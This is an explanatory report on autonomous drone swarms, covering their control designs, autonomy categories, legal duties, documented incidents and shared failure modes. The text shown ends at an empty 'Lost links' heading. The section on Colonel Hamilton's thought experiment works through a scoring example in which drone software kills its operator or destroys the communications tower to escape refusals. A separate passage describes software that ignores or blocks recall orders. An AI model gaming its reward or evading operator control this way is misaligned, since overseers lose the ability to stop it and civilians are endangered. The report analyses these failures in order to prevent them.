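# Rogue autonomous drone swarms: how they fail and who is accountable for activating them

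## Drone swarms and what it means to activate one

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate their actions under the direction of one or a few people. Most are aircraft, but boats and ground robots can swarm too. Armed forces want swarms because many drones arriving at once can overwhelm a defence, and because one operator can do work that would otherwise require a pilot for each aircraft. But a person who no longer steers each drone may no longer choose each target either. If software makes that choice, it can choose wrongly and cause an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that nobody in command meant to attack. How that happens and who is accountable for it depend largely on what a person decided before launch.

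### Swarms and salvos

Drone swarms have no agreed definition. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, proposed a working definition of multi-robot systems in which the robots "coordinate their actions to work collectively towards the execution of a goal". This depends on whether each drone adjusts to what the others are doing, not on how many there are, though some experts accept two robots as a swarm and others want at least 40. Intel's light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics flew 1,218 drones but was not a swarm in this sense, because an external computer commanded each one. Everyday usage is looser. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) counts "swarm" among the most overused words of the war in Ukraine, with large Russian attacks by Shahed drones as the usual example.

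Operation Spider's Web used as many drones as a swarm might, but it was not a swarm. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched small explosive quadcopters from cabins that trucks had carried close to Russian air bases, and by its own count hit 41 aircraft. The President of Ukraine's *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory* (2025) records President Volodymyr Zelensky saying that evening that the operation used 117 drones, "with a corresponding number of drone operators involved", which suggests one pilot per drone. The Security Service of Ukraine's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis* supports this reading, since it describes the service's best drone operators gathering at a combat control point on the day of the attack.

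The drones were partly automated. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'* describes drones that lost their signal, switched to a pre-planned route with the help of AI, and set off their warheads automatically on reaching the target. But the operators still picked the final targets on their screens, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and none of these accounts describes one drone adjusting to another. The pilots did the coordinating. Automation within a drone is separate from coordination among drones, and a force can have either without the other. After a separately piloted drone hits the wrong target, an investigator can start by asking its pilot what was on the screen, but a swarm has no pilot for each drone.

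### How a swarm divides the work

Under central control, a single controller (in a true swarm, itself one of the drones) turns the operator's command into tasks for all the other drones. An enemy who destroys the controller therefore cripples the group. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a remedy in which control passes to another drone by a fixed rule, for instance to the one with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest.

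In leader-based control, the operator sends commands to several leader drones, and each leader directs its own squad. A swarm organized this way survives breaks in communication better, but orders take longer to reach every drone as the swarm grows.

Distributed control has no leaders. The operator broadcasts one command to the whole group, and software on each drone works out that drone's part. The drones can divide tasks by vote or auction. In an auction, each drone might bid for a target according to its distance and payload, and the best-placed drone takes it. Distributed control removes the single point of failure but makes particular actions harder to predict. Designers can restore some predictability by giving every drone a fixed library of behaviours from which the operator picks, but the library is of little use in situations its programmers did not foresee. Real designs mix these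 methods, and each needs a composition rule for combining the drones' separate readings into one group decision.

Drones can coordinate without a radio. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an article from *The Economist* reprinted in The Straits Times, explains that Russia's V2U attack drones do this with wings of different colours. A red drone might go for the highest-priority target and an orange one for the second. If the orange drone's camera shows that the red one is missing, the orange drone takes over the first target.

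### From launch to attack

The operator runs the swarm, and the commander authorises its use and sets its task and limits. Before launch, they give the swarm an area, a description of what to attack and usually a time limit. The drones then fly to the area and search it. When a camera or other sensor detects an object, software compares it with the description, and if the match is good enough, the object becomes a candidate target. The swarm selects among the candidates and assigns one or more drones to attack each target it selects. A person could intervene at any of these points, but activation is the human act after which the swarm may select and attack targets without further human input.

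This changes how planners prepare for a flight. When the US Air Force tested its Perdix swarm, 103 tiny drones released from military aircraft, its procedures called for a flight plan for each drone. The drones worked out their paths in the air, so no such plans could exist. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that the planners had to shift from "you need a flight plan" to "you need a box".

Suppose a commander authorises 30 armed drones to attack armoured vehicles for 20 minutes inside a box of 4 km by 3 km. The drones recognise vehicles with onboard cameras and divide the targets among themselves. One operator monitors all 30 over a radio link that may fail. At activation, the commander and the operator have approved a type of target, an area and a period, but neither has picked out a particular vehicle. Their approval also covers an armoured vehicle that drives into the box in the fifteenth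 minute.

### Levels of autonomy

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a US Department of Defense policy directive, contains the most widely cited categories of weapon autonomy, which are based on who selects the target.

- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The weapon may find and track candidates, time the shot and home in by itself.
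- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous one whose design lets the operator step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. People usually reserve "fully autonomous" for weapons without that provision.

Most autonomous weapons need senior approval that semi-autonomous ones do not. The 30-drone mission's category depends on whether the operator chose a "specific target group". The directive's definition includes a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. "Armoured vehicles in this box" is a class, so the mission is autonomous. If the operator had instead selected one column that a scout drone was filming, the same aircraft with the same software would be flying a semi-autonomous mission.

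The mission is also operator-supervised, so long as the operator has a working way to call off an attack. Because the definition concerns design, the label still applies if the radio link drops in the sixth minute, even though the operator can no longer call off an attack. The drones' next actions depend on their lost-link behaviour, the response programmed for that event.

Even a carefully chosen target group can break up before a swarm reaches it. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not specify whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one. It is hard to see how much of the operator's selection would still apply, since software would have to judge again which tanks had belonged to the formation. These definitions come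 from the directive's 2023 text, which a 2026 White House memorandum required the Pentagon to review and update within 90 days.

### What "in the loop" can mean

Public debate mostly uses the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" instead. A human is "in the loop" if they must act before the weapon attacks, and "on the loop" if they watch and can intervene. Just Security roughly matches the first term to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to operator-supervised ones. In practice, people use "in the loop" to describe acts that have little in common.

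A Spider's Web pilot looked at an aircraft on a screen and chose it as a target. With Pasika, a Ukrainian system, the drones fly themselves to an area and circle until the operator identifies targets and tells them to strike. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can run a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator had to approve or abort each attack the drone proposed. The user chooses to require this approval and could stop requiring it without changing the aircraft.

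The combat missions of the Ukrainian company Swarmer are harder to classify as semi-autonomous or autonomous. A September 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report, reprinted in To Vima as *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, describes a team that usually consists of one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. The operator assigns them an area to search for a Russian position, along with "the command to engage when it is spotted". The drones then determine when to release the bombs and which of them does so. The quoted phrase could mean that the operator orders the attack after the drones have found something, or that the operator gives the order beforehand and it takes effect when they do. The swarm is a semi-autonomous weapon under the first reading and an autonomous one under the second, unless the operator has already singled out the position. Swarmer says a human ultimately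 decides whether to pull the trigger, which is compatible with both readings.

Official language does little to clarify what activating a swarm means. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes "human in the loop" systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions", and envisages a move to systems in which AI initiates them under human monitoring. Read literally, this puts the commander of the 30 drones in the loop because he or she initiated the action, even without ever seeing a vehicle. It is more informative to ask what the person had seen when giving the order and what he or she could still stop afterwards.

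### The three duties in attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, binds states and people, not machines. It gives three main duties to those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack. Distinction requires them to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect from it would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. Precautions require them to take feasible care, including checking that the target is military, choosing means that spare civilians, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The US Department of Defense likewise puts the obligation to follow the law of war on the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon. In the 30-drone mission, the commander has to do much of this work before launch, when nobody has yet seen the vehicles.

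### What swarms do in 2025 and 2026

The swarms used in combat are small. The Ukrainian officer whom To Vima quotes said his unit had used Swarmer's software more than a hundred times, typically with three drones, while other units had flown as many as eight. The company had tested the software with 25. A planner, an operator and a navigator ran a mission that would otherwise have needed nine people. The targets included Russian soldiers as well as equipment and infrastructure. Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, thought these deployments fell short of what many people would call a full swarm.

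Accounts from 2026 are similar. In *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*, an AFP report published by The Standard in May, Swarmer's US chief executive, Alex Fink, said the company's early technology was first used in combat in April 2024. He described two modes of operation. In one, pilots take over by hand once the drones reach the area. In the other, operators select targets and the drones carry out the strikes. He said humans should decide what is a valid target. This supports the more restrictive reading of the earlier report, though his company sells the technology. In the same article, the head of Ukraine's military AI centre said drone swarms were still being tested. The two probably differ on how large or independent a group of drones must be to count as a swarm.

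Other Ukrainian units also have one person running several drones. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reported in August that the drone unit Lasar's Group assigns a whole raid to one operator. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes groups of cargo drones at the front in November. The operator marks an area on a map, software calculates routes that avoid collisions, and the operator flies each drone by hand only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. These drones carry supplies and, as described, don't need to respond to each other, so they show how many drones one operator can manage but provide little evidence about machine targeting. The Russian V2U is more troubling in that respect. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous after its deployment in February 2025, and Just Security notes reports that it can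 find, select and attack targets without an operator.

The large drone counts come from demonstrations. Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026) reports that on 20 January 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed a swarm test by the National University of Defense Technology, a military university. According to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), the claim was that a single soldier could control more than 200 drones. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), CETC, a state-owned electronics group, claims that one person can control 96 drones, and its engineers told state television that the drones could finish a mission together "even with zero signal". In March Chinese state media showed the Atlas swarm in what EurAsian Times (2026) describes as a demonstration running from reconnaissance to precision strike. The United States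 released a video in January of several small drones hitting targets in quick succession after an operator had selected a target.

These were tests, not combat. They show that the software can hold a group together under conditions its owners chose, without an enemy jamming the radio or hiding among civilians. The word "control" also overstates the operator's role, because one soldier may be able to launch and recall 200 drones but could hardly examine 200 targets in the time an attack takes.

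Thirty drones is more than the eight that Ukrainian units had reportedly flown in combat by September 2025 and slightly more than the 25 in Swarmer's tests, but far below the Chinese figure. Some Ukrainian analysts cited by The Straits Times in 2026 expected mature swarms of tens of drones in two or three years. They saw the main obstacle as the radio networks that larger groups use to share data.

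## What counts as a rogue swarm

People call a drone swarm "rogue" when it harms someone nobody expected it to harm. The word covers at least four different events, each with a different cause and a different remedy. In the 30-drone mission against armoured vehicles, they might look like this:

- A bad instruction, carried out correctly. The commander draws the box across a road that armoured ambulances use. The drones find armoured vehicles in the box and attack them, as ordered.
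- An error. One drone's navigation drifts and it attacks a vehicle outside the box, or its software takes a harvester for a tank.
- Enemy interference. The enemy broadcasts false satellite signals, so that the drones search an area full of friendly troops, or breaks into the command link and gives its own orders.
- A goal conflict. The operator calls off the attack and the order arrives, but the software carries on, or blocks further orders, because stopping would lower a score that its developers trained it to raise.

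Only the goal conflict resembles the robot revolts in films. From the ground, all four can look the same, since witnesses to a burning ambulance can't tell why a drone hit it. A swarm that keeps attacking after a recall order may have a broken receiver, and repairing the receiver would solve the problem. If the cause is a goal conflict, a working receiver would make no difference, or the software would try to work around it.

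### "Failure" and "unintended engagement"

The US Department of Defense directive on weapon autonomy defines two terms that apply across these four events. One is failure, which means an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". The many possible causes the directive lists include human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, coding errors, jamming, decoys, supply chain tampering and unanticipated battlefield situations.

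In the directive, "unintended engagements" include attacks on the wrong target and collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. So the term describes whom or what the system hit, unlike "failure", which describes how it performed.

| Event | Is it a failure? | Is it an unintended engagement? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad instruction, carried out correctly | Arguable | Yes if the commander did not mean to hit those people, no if he or she did |
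| Error | Yes | Only if force reaches an unintended person or object, or does unacceptable collateral damage |
| Enemy interference | Yes | Same as for an error |
| Goal conflict | Yes, since the system does not perform as intended | Yes if it attacks something the operator has ruled out |

A bad instruction is hard to classify. The swarm that hits the ambulances performs as designed but not as the commander intended, and the definition of a failure uses the phrase "intended or designed". The definition also lists "human error" as a cause, which suggests that a carelessly drawn map box could count as a failure. A commander who deliberately sends a swarm against a crowded market causes neither a failure nor an unintended engagement, because the system works and hits the chosen target. Other rules forbid that order, but a force could eliminate both failures and unintended engagements, as the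 directive defines them, and still commit atrocities with its drones.

Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. An unintended engagement therefore does not prove that a swarm has escaped control, because senior officials accept the risk of some such events when they approve a weapon.

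The directive does not name goal conflict among the causes of failure. It comes closest in two other places, where it requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" and requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate an AI system that behaves in unintended ways. An off switch helps with most errors, but it helps less if the software has learned to act against the switch.

### The Zaporizhzhia attack

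On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia without transmitting any radio signals. They were Molniyas, a mass-produced fixed-wing type, and their operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. One failed to clear an apartment building on its approach and exploded against the wall, near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

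This account comes from Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, both based on a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told The New York Times that this was the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians.

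Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises what Ukrainian investigators found in the wreckage of this drone and other Molniyas that had struck the city. The drones had video cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. They carried a Jetson Orin, an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were unencrypted, so the investigators could read them. They included pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed which kinds of object its developers had trained it to recognise and attack.

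The rest is inference, though much of it is reasonable. The missing antennas are strong evidence against radio control, and none of these accounts mentions a fibre-optic cable, the other common way to steer a drone through jamming. But the code shows only what the drone could aim at, and the accounts describe no log of the final approach that might show its actual target. Investigators believe, based on where its operators had sent it and what its software could recognise, that the drone was heading for the station's propane tanks.

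The investigators also belong to one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. But Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the newspaper's article.

It is also uncertain how much the software chose. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* describes operators directing the drone to a specific petrol station. According to Digi24's *În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul*, operators programmed the drone to hit that station, and the AI chose the exact point of impact. Hindustan Times, by contrast, describes operators sending the drone to an area without designating a target.

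Under the US definition, the drone's classification depends on whether people or software selected the target. If people selected this station and software only picked out the tanks on its forecourt, the drone might count as semi-autonomous. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank it came across, the software selected the target. The code reportedly listed classes of object, which suggests the drone was autonomous but does not prove it.

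These accounts also do not establish that the six drones were a swarm. The drones sent no radio signals to each other. Russia's V2U drones can coordinate by sight, but nobody has reported that these Molniyas can. Six drones that separately followed similar programs to the same place would have looked much like a swarm to the air defenders below.

On any of these readings, the drone did not escape its operators' control. People trained it to find objects like those at the station, others sent it there, and it flew towards the objects until it hit a wall. Digi24 reports that Vadim Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the newspaper it was a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to follow certain objects. The three victims died because of a flying error during an attack that people had ordered, and a human pilot could have made the same error.

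It would have been an escape if, for example, the drone had left the petrol station to hunt for a kind of target outside its programming, or had continued after an order to stop. This drone could not receive such an order because its makers had given it no radio link. They had given up control before launch rather than losing it in flight, but that made the people sheltering by the wall no safer.

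In US terms the crash was a failure. Whether it was also an unintended engagement depends on what the Russian commanders were prepared to accept. An explosion among propane tanks close to an apartment building could easily have killed people too. If the planners foresaw that and went ahead, the attack combined an error with a bad instruction. Better obstacle avoidance would have fixed only the error, by letting the drone reach the tanks.

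Tom's Hardware reports that the city's defenders have since propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, and have put up roughly 240 miles of anti-drone netting. The sheeting may protect the tanks, but a drone that cannot find its target still has to come down somewhere, so how it is programmed to respond could matter as much to people nearby as how accurately it aims.

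### The "Terminator" drones

A weapon can be fully autonomous and still do exactly what its users want. On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukraine had tested ten fully autonomous drones on Russian soldiers two years earlier. The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who had supplied the technology and spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him: "Everything it sees will be killed."

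Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reports that the quadcopters in the test flew for about ten minutes, covering three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, and then switched to "Terminator" mode. In this mode, they searched a defined area and attacked whatever their software recognised there. Operators received no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones later inspected the area, and Kokhanovskyy said the targets had included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

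The evidence for this is thin. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* reports that Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test, and that a military unit near the two towns carried it out. Nobody has video of the attacks. The unit inferred the deaths from what it saw afterwards through the piloted drones, on a stretch of front where many other weapons were killing people. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in the technology, although he said that Ukraine never put it into wider use. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. An officer from another unit told New Scientist that his regiment always keeps an operator in control.

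If the story is true, the ten drones did what they were instructed to do. Tom's Hardware notes that this was neither an accident nor an AI gone rogue, because the unit had switched the drones to that mode on purpose. The danger came from the instruction to attack "everything" in an area, which includes a medic, a soldier trying to surrender and a farmer who has come back for his animals. If one of them had been there and matched what the software was looking for, the drones would have attacked without any malfunction.

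Cutting the radio link prevents an enemy from jamming or hijacking it, though decoys and false navigation signals remain possible. But the operator can then no longer stop an attack if the instruction was bad or the software has made a mistake. The missing link also makes later investigation harder. According to Small Wars Journal, such weapons may leave few operator logs or video feeds, the kind of records that inquiries into mistaken strikes depend on.

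Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* observes that neither "Terminator" mode nor the Zaporizhzhia drone involved military AI adapting to battlefield data. That makes it harder to attribute either attack to software drifting from its original purpose after launch.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Before 2026, a UN report on Libya was the usual evidence that autonomous drones had already hunted people. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts described an offensive that began near Tripoli a year earlier, in which forces of the Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, drove back the commander Khalifa Haftar's forces. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the Red Cross's online casebook, reprints the key passage. In it, the panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and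 remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel added that these autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

The passage supports much less than news outlets claimed when they reported it as the first case of killer robots hunting humans. It joins piloted and autonomous weapons with an "or", so it does not establish which of them hit whom. Even a drone that can attack without a data link may have had one that day. The panel also does not report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The phrase "significant casualties" directly follows a mention of Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to refer to losses of those systems, although an analysis from The Verge, which Rešlová also reprints, took it to refer to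 Haftar's forces.

Specialists read the passage differently. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, thought it "heavily implies" that the Kargu-2 had used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the drone could work autonomously but doubted that anyone knew whether it had. He also pointed out that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute any death to a particular weapon.

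The Turkish side denied the autonomous attacks. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports a denial by the manufacturer, STM, and TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes a Turkish official, İsmail Demir, saying that the armed forces have a clear procedure for issuing the final order. Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya several times, but never with permission to let AI select and hit targets. All of them had reason to deny it, and outsiders have little to check the denials against because, as Kallenborn put it, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually."

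Even the boldest reading does not describe a rogue weapon, because a drone programmed to attack without a link to its operator is following its program when it does so. The legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu argues in *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021) that the debate over whether a robot had killed someone unsupervised missed the more important question of whether commanders could lawfully use the drone in those circumstances. Retreating fighters may be wounded or trying to surrender. Nasu warns that a commander who launches the drone knowing its software cannot recognise this may in effect have ordered that no one be spared. Such an order would be wrong even if every drone worked perfectly.

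### Colonel Hamilton's drone

The events in the best-known story of a drone attacking its operator never happened, even in simulation. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. Asia Times reported that he described a simulated drone assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so the operator's refusals kept it from earning that reward. According to the society's summary, the drone killed the operator and, after its trainers penalised that, destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

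The story spread around the world within days. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. He said that the Air Force had never run such a simulation and that the scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

So the story provides no evidence about how any real drone behaves, but it does illustrate a real problem with goals that leave out part of what their authors want. Suppose the software earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys, and the operator forbids three attacks out of ten. Obeying earns 70 points, while killing the operator and then destroying all ten sites earns 100. The developers notice and subtract 50 points for killing the operator, which brings that plan down to 50, so obedience now scores higher. But destroying the tower instead also stops the refusals and carries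 no penalty, so that plan earns 100.

Software can do this without malice or self-awareness if it searches for the highest-scoring plan and its score counts destroyed sites but gives no weight to the operator's right to refuse. Each penalty blocks only one way around a refusal, so the developers have to think of every way in advance.

A better repair is to treat silence as a refusal and award points only for attacks that the operator has approved. Wrecking the tower then earns the drone nothing, because no approvals can arrive. The original story therefore works only if the drone may attack whenever it does not hear a "no", since a drone that needed a "yes" before each attack would have gained nothing by cutting itself off. But the repaired score still rewards anything that produces more approvals, including a misleading picture on the operator's screen.

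Whether a real swarm could behave this way depends on how its developers built it. Investigators say the Zaporizhzhia drone's software followed a course and matched camera images to types of object. Nothing in their description suggests that it compared plans for dealing with an operator, and it had no link through which an operator could have refused. Software that learns to plan whole missions by trial and error in simulation is more likely to behave this way, particularly if drones in the simulation can affect the operator's link.

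This kind of goal conflict also begins with a bad instruction, but a developer gives it during training. The commander who later activates the swarm can check the map box and the target description, but may never have seen the score. Testers are better placed to catch the fault because they can leave the tower within the drones' reach, have a simulated operator refuse some attacks, and see what the software does.

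## Errors that every drone in a swarm shares

Every drone in a swarm runs a copy of the same software, so they all have the same flaws and can fail in the same way at the same time when they meet the same conditions. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. For example, a flaw in the software that reads the battery gauge can bring down the whole swarm, unlike a cracked propeller, which brings down only one drone.

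The US Navy experienced a fairly harmless shared error in May 2025, while launching 30 drone boats that ran on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported that the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They became a hazard to other vessels, and personnel were still towing them ashore at nine the next morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number of idled boats at over a dozen. An armed aircraft has fewer safe ways to fail than a boat, which usually stays afloat when it stops.

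### Misread targets

If the software mistakes a lorry for an armoured vehicle and no operator has to approve the attack, the swarm may hit the lorry before anyone has looked at the image. From the air, a vehicle may cover only a few pixels. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of public detection software on 3,316 frames from a new, unpublished European military dataset. The best program scored 29.3 out of 100 for average precision, which is higher when a program finds more of the objects, raises fewer false alarms and draws boxes more accurately around what it finds. On small objects seen from the air, no program scored above 10 on a stricter version of the measure.

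Military developers can probably do better. These programs had trained on civilian pictures, and they sometimes lost points for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box. They also lost points for missing vehicles, but a drone that misses a vehicle doesn't hurt anyone in it. Mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military one is the dangerous error, and this test could not measure it because the researchers merged tanks, cars and vans into a single class.

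Civilian research gives some idea of how often software confuses vehicles. In *UAV-Based Intelligent Traffic Surveillance System* (2025), software identified vehicle types correctly 90.3% of the time in drone footage taken at 200 metres, and 3.5% of its detections were false, such as shadows or road markings. *Toward Unified Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification and Automatic License Plate Recognition* (2026) reports that types of lorry were often confused and that night-time infrared images were a main source of error. Neither study involved armoured vehicles, but the findings on lorries are relevant because both armies and civilians use them.

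An accuracy figure also doesn't show whether errors follow a pattern, which matters in a swarm. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, distinguish accuracy, the probability of an acceptable response, from bias, a persistent structure in the unacceptable ones. Suppose two programs each misread 1% of lorries, one at random and the other whenever a lorry has a long pipe on its roof. They are equally accurate, but a pipe-laying crew has little to fear from the first program and could lose every lorry to the second.

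### Unfamiliar conditions and decoys

Recognition software works best on objects that resemble those in its training images. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, review evidence that detectors get worse when the weather, the surroundings or the look of the objects changes. They also say that a shortage of military images makes a mismatch between training images and real conditions more likely. Such a mismatch affects the whole swarm at once. If the developers collected their images in summer, for example, the first snow affects all 30 drones.

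*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, refers to an old and possibly apocryphal story about software that seemed to recognise tanks but had instead learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Such software would pass any test in which the weather predicted whether a tank was present in the same way as in its training.

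More training can improve a program's performance on some images and worsen it on others. When Liezenga and colleagues gave one program extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities, its score on aerial images rose from 17.5 to 27.1, but its score on ground images fell from 26.9 to 18.9. The comparison is imperfect because all the aerial images came from France and all the ground images from Norway. Simulated images can fill some gaps in training data, and Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work in which such images improved the detection of military vehicles. But simulated images also differ from real ones in ways that can lower performance in the field, and every drone in the swarm then has the same weaknesses.

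An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. A decoy resembles a target closely enough for the software to accept it, and it endangers civilians if it draws an attack to a place where they live or work. Homeland Security Newswire adds that deception could also distort how a weapon adapts if it keeps learning in service. Few results have been published on decoys against autonomous drones, but software that mistakes a shadow for a vehicle even when no one is trying to deceive it is probably not hard to fool. A decoy that works on one drone will probably work on any other with the same software and a similar view.

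Disguise can also endanger civilians. If an army hides its vehicles under civilian tarpaulins, the attacker may broaden the target description to cover those vehicles, and more real civilian lorries will then match it.

### Drift, jamming and false positions

A drone can recognise its targets correctly and still attack in the wrong place. Without satellite signals, it may have to estimate its position from its own motion, and small errors add up. A heading error of one degree puts a drone almost 900 metres off course after 50 km and about 17 km off after 1,000 km.

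Jamming drowns out satellite signals, so the drone has to fall back on such estimates. False signals can be worse, because they give the drone a wrong position that looks normal. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that officials and analysts suspected jamming and false signals after strike drones strayed into Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania within about 48 hours in March 2026. Ukraine had aimed the drones at Russian ports, some of them up to 1,000 km from its territory. One drone hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station but injured nobody. It is unclear whether Russia steered the drones there deliberately or was only trying to protect its ports.

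The strays were a small fraction of the attack, which the Finnish military put at about 2,500 drones in a single week, according to Forsal's *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO. Sąsiad Rosji traci cierpliwość*. But Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, report that at least four more drones later entered Baltic airspace one night in November, and that one of that night's warnings covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people.

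Nobody has reported that these drones were a swarm, but they are relevant because interference can reach every vulnerable receiver in range, whoever owns it. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes a Finnair flight that had to climb again near Kuopio, Finland, after interference disrupted its approach. The airliner's crew could try again from another direction, whereas an attack drone has only the responses that its developers gave it.

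The drones in a swarm may not be able to detect a shared position error by comparing their positions. If false signals shift them all by the same distance in the same direction, the distances between them still look correct. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) recommends checking against fixed outside references, such as landmarks, but reports that this check fails when the references share an error and that camera-based positioning works only within a limited range.

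Suppose false signals lead the drones in the 30-drone mission two kilometres east of where their software places them. The commander's 4 km by 3 km box then protects nobody, because the software uses the same false position to check whether the drones are inside it, as it would for any geofence.

### Old mission data

Some shared errors come from data loaded before launch, such as the mapped operating area, the target description and the list of places to avoid. Suppose planners load the list at six, a clinic moves into an empty school at seven, and the drones take off at eight. Every drone carries a list that omits the clinic. Software tests would not reveal this error because the software is working correctly.

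The situation can also change after launch. UNIDIR gives the example of a weapon that is allowed to attack any unidentified moving vehicle until an ambulance or a bus full of civilians appears. A human pilot might notice a change they hadn't expected, but the drones will respond only if someone prepared them for it and their sensors can detect it.

Instructions that suit one stage of a mission can also be dangerous in another, such as when software that steers a boat well in open water runs while the boat is being towed. In June 2025 the US Navy tested drone boats that support vessels first had to tow out to sea. According to an account quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*, the plan was to leave the autonomy software off until the boats were far enough out, but that precaution failed on one boat. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned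 vessel flipped a support boat* reports that the Navy urgently asked the Coast Guard and harbour patrol to help rescue a tugboat captain from the water.

### Lost links

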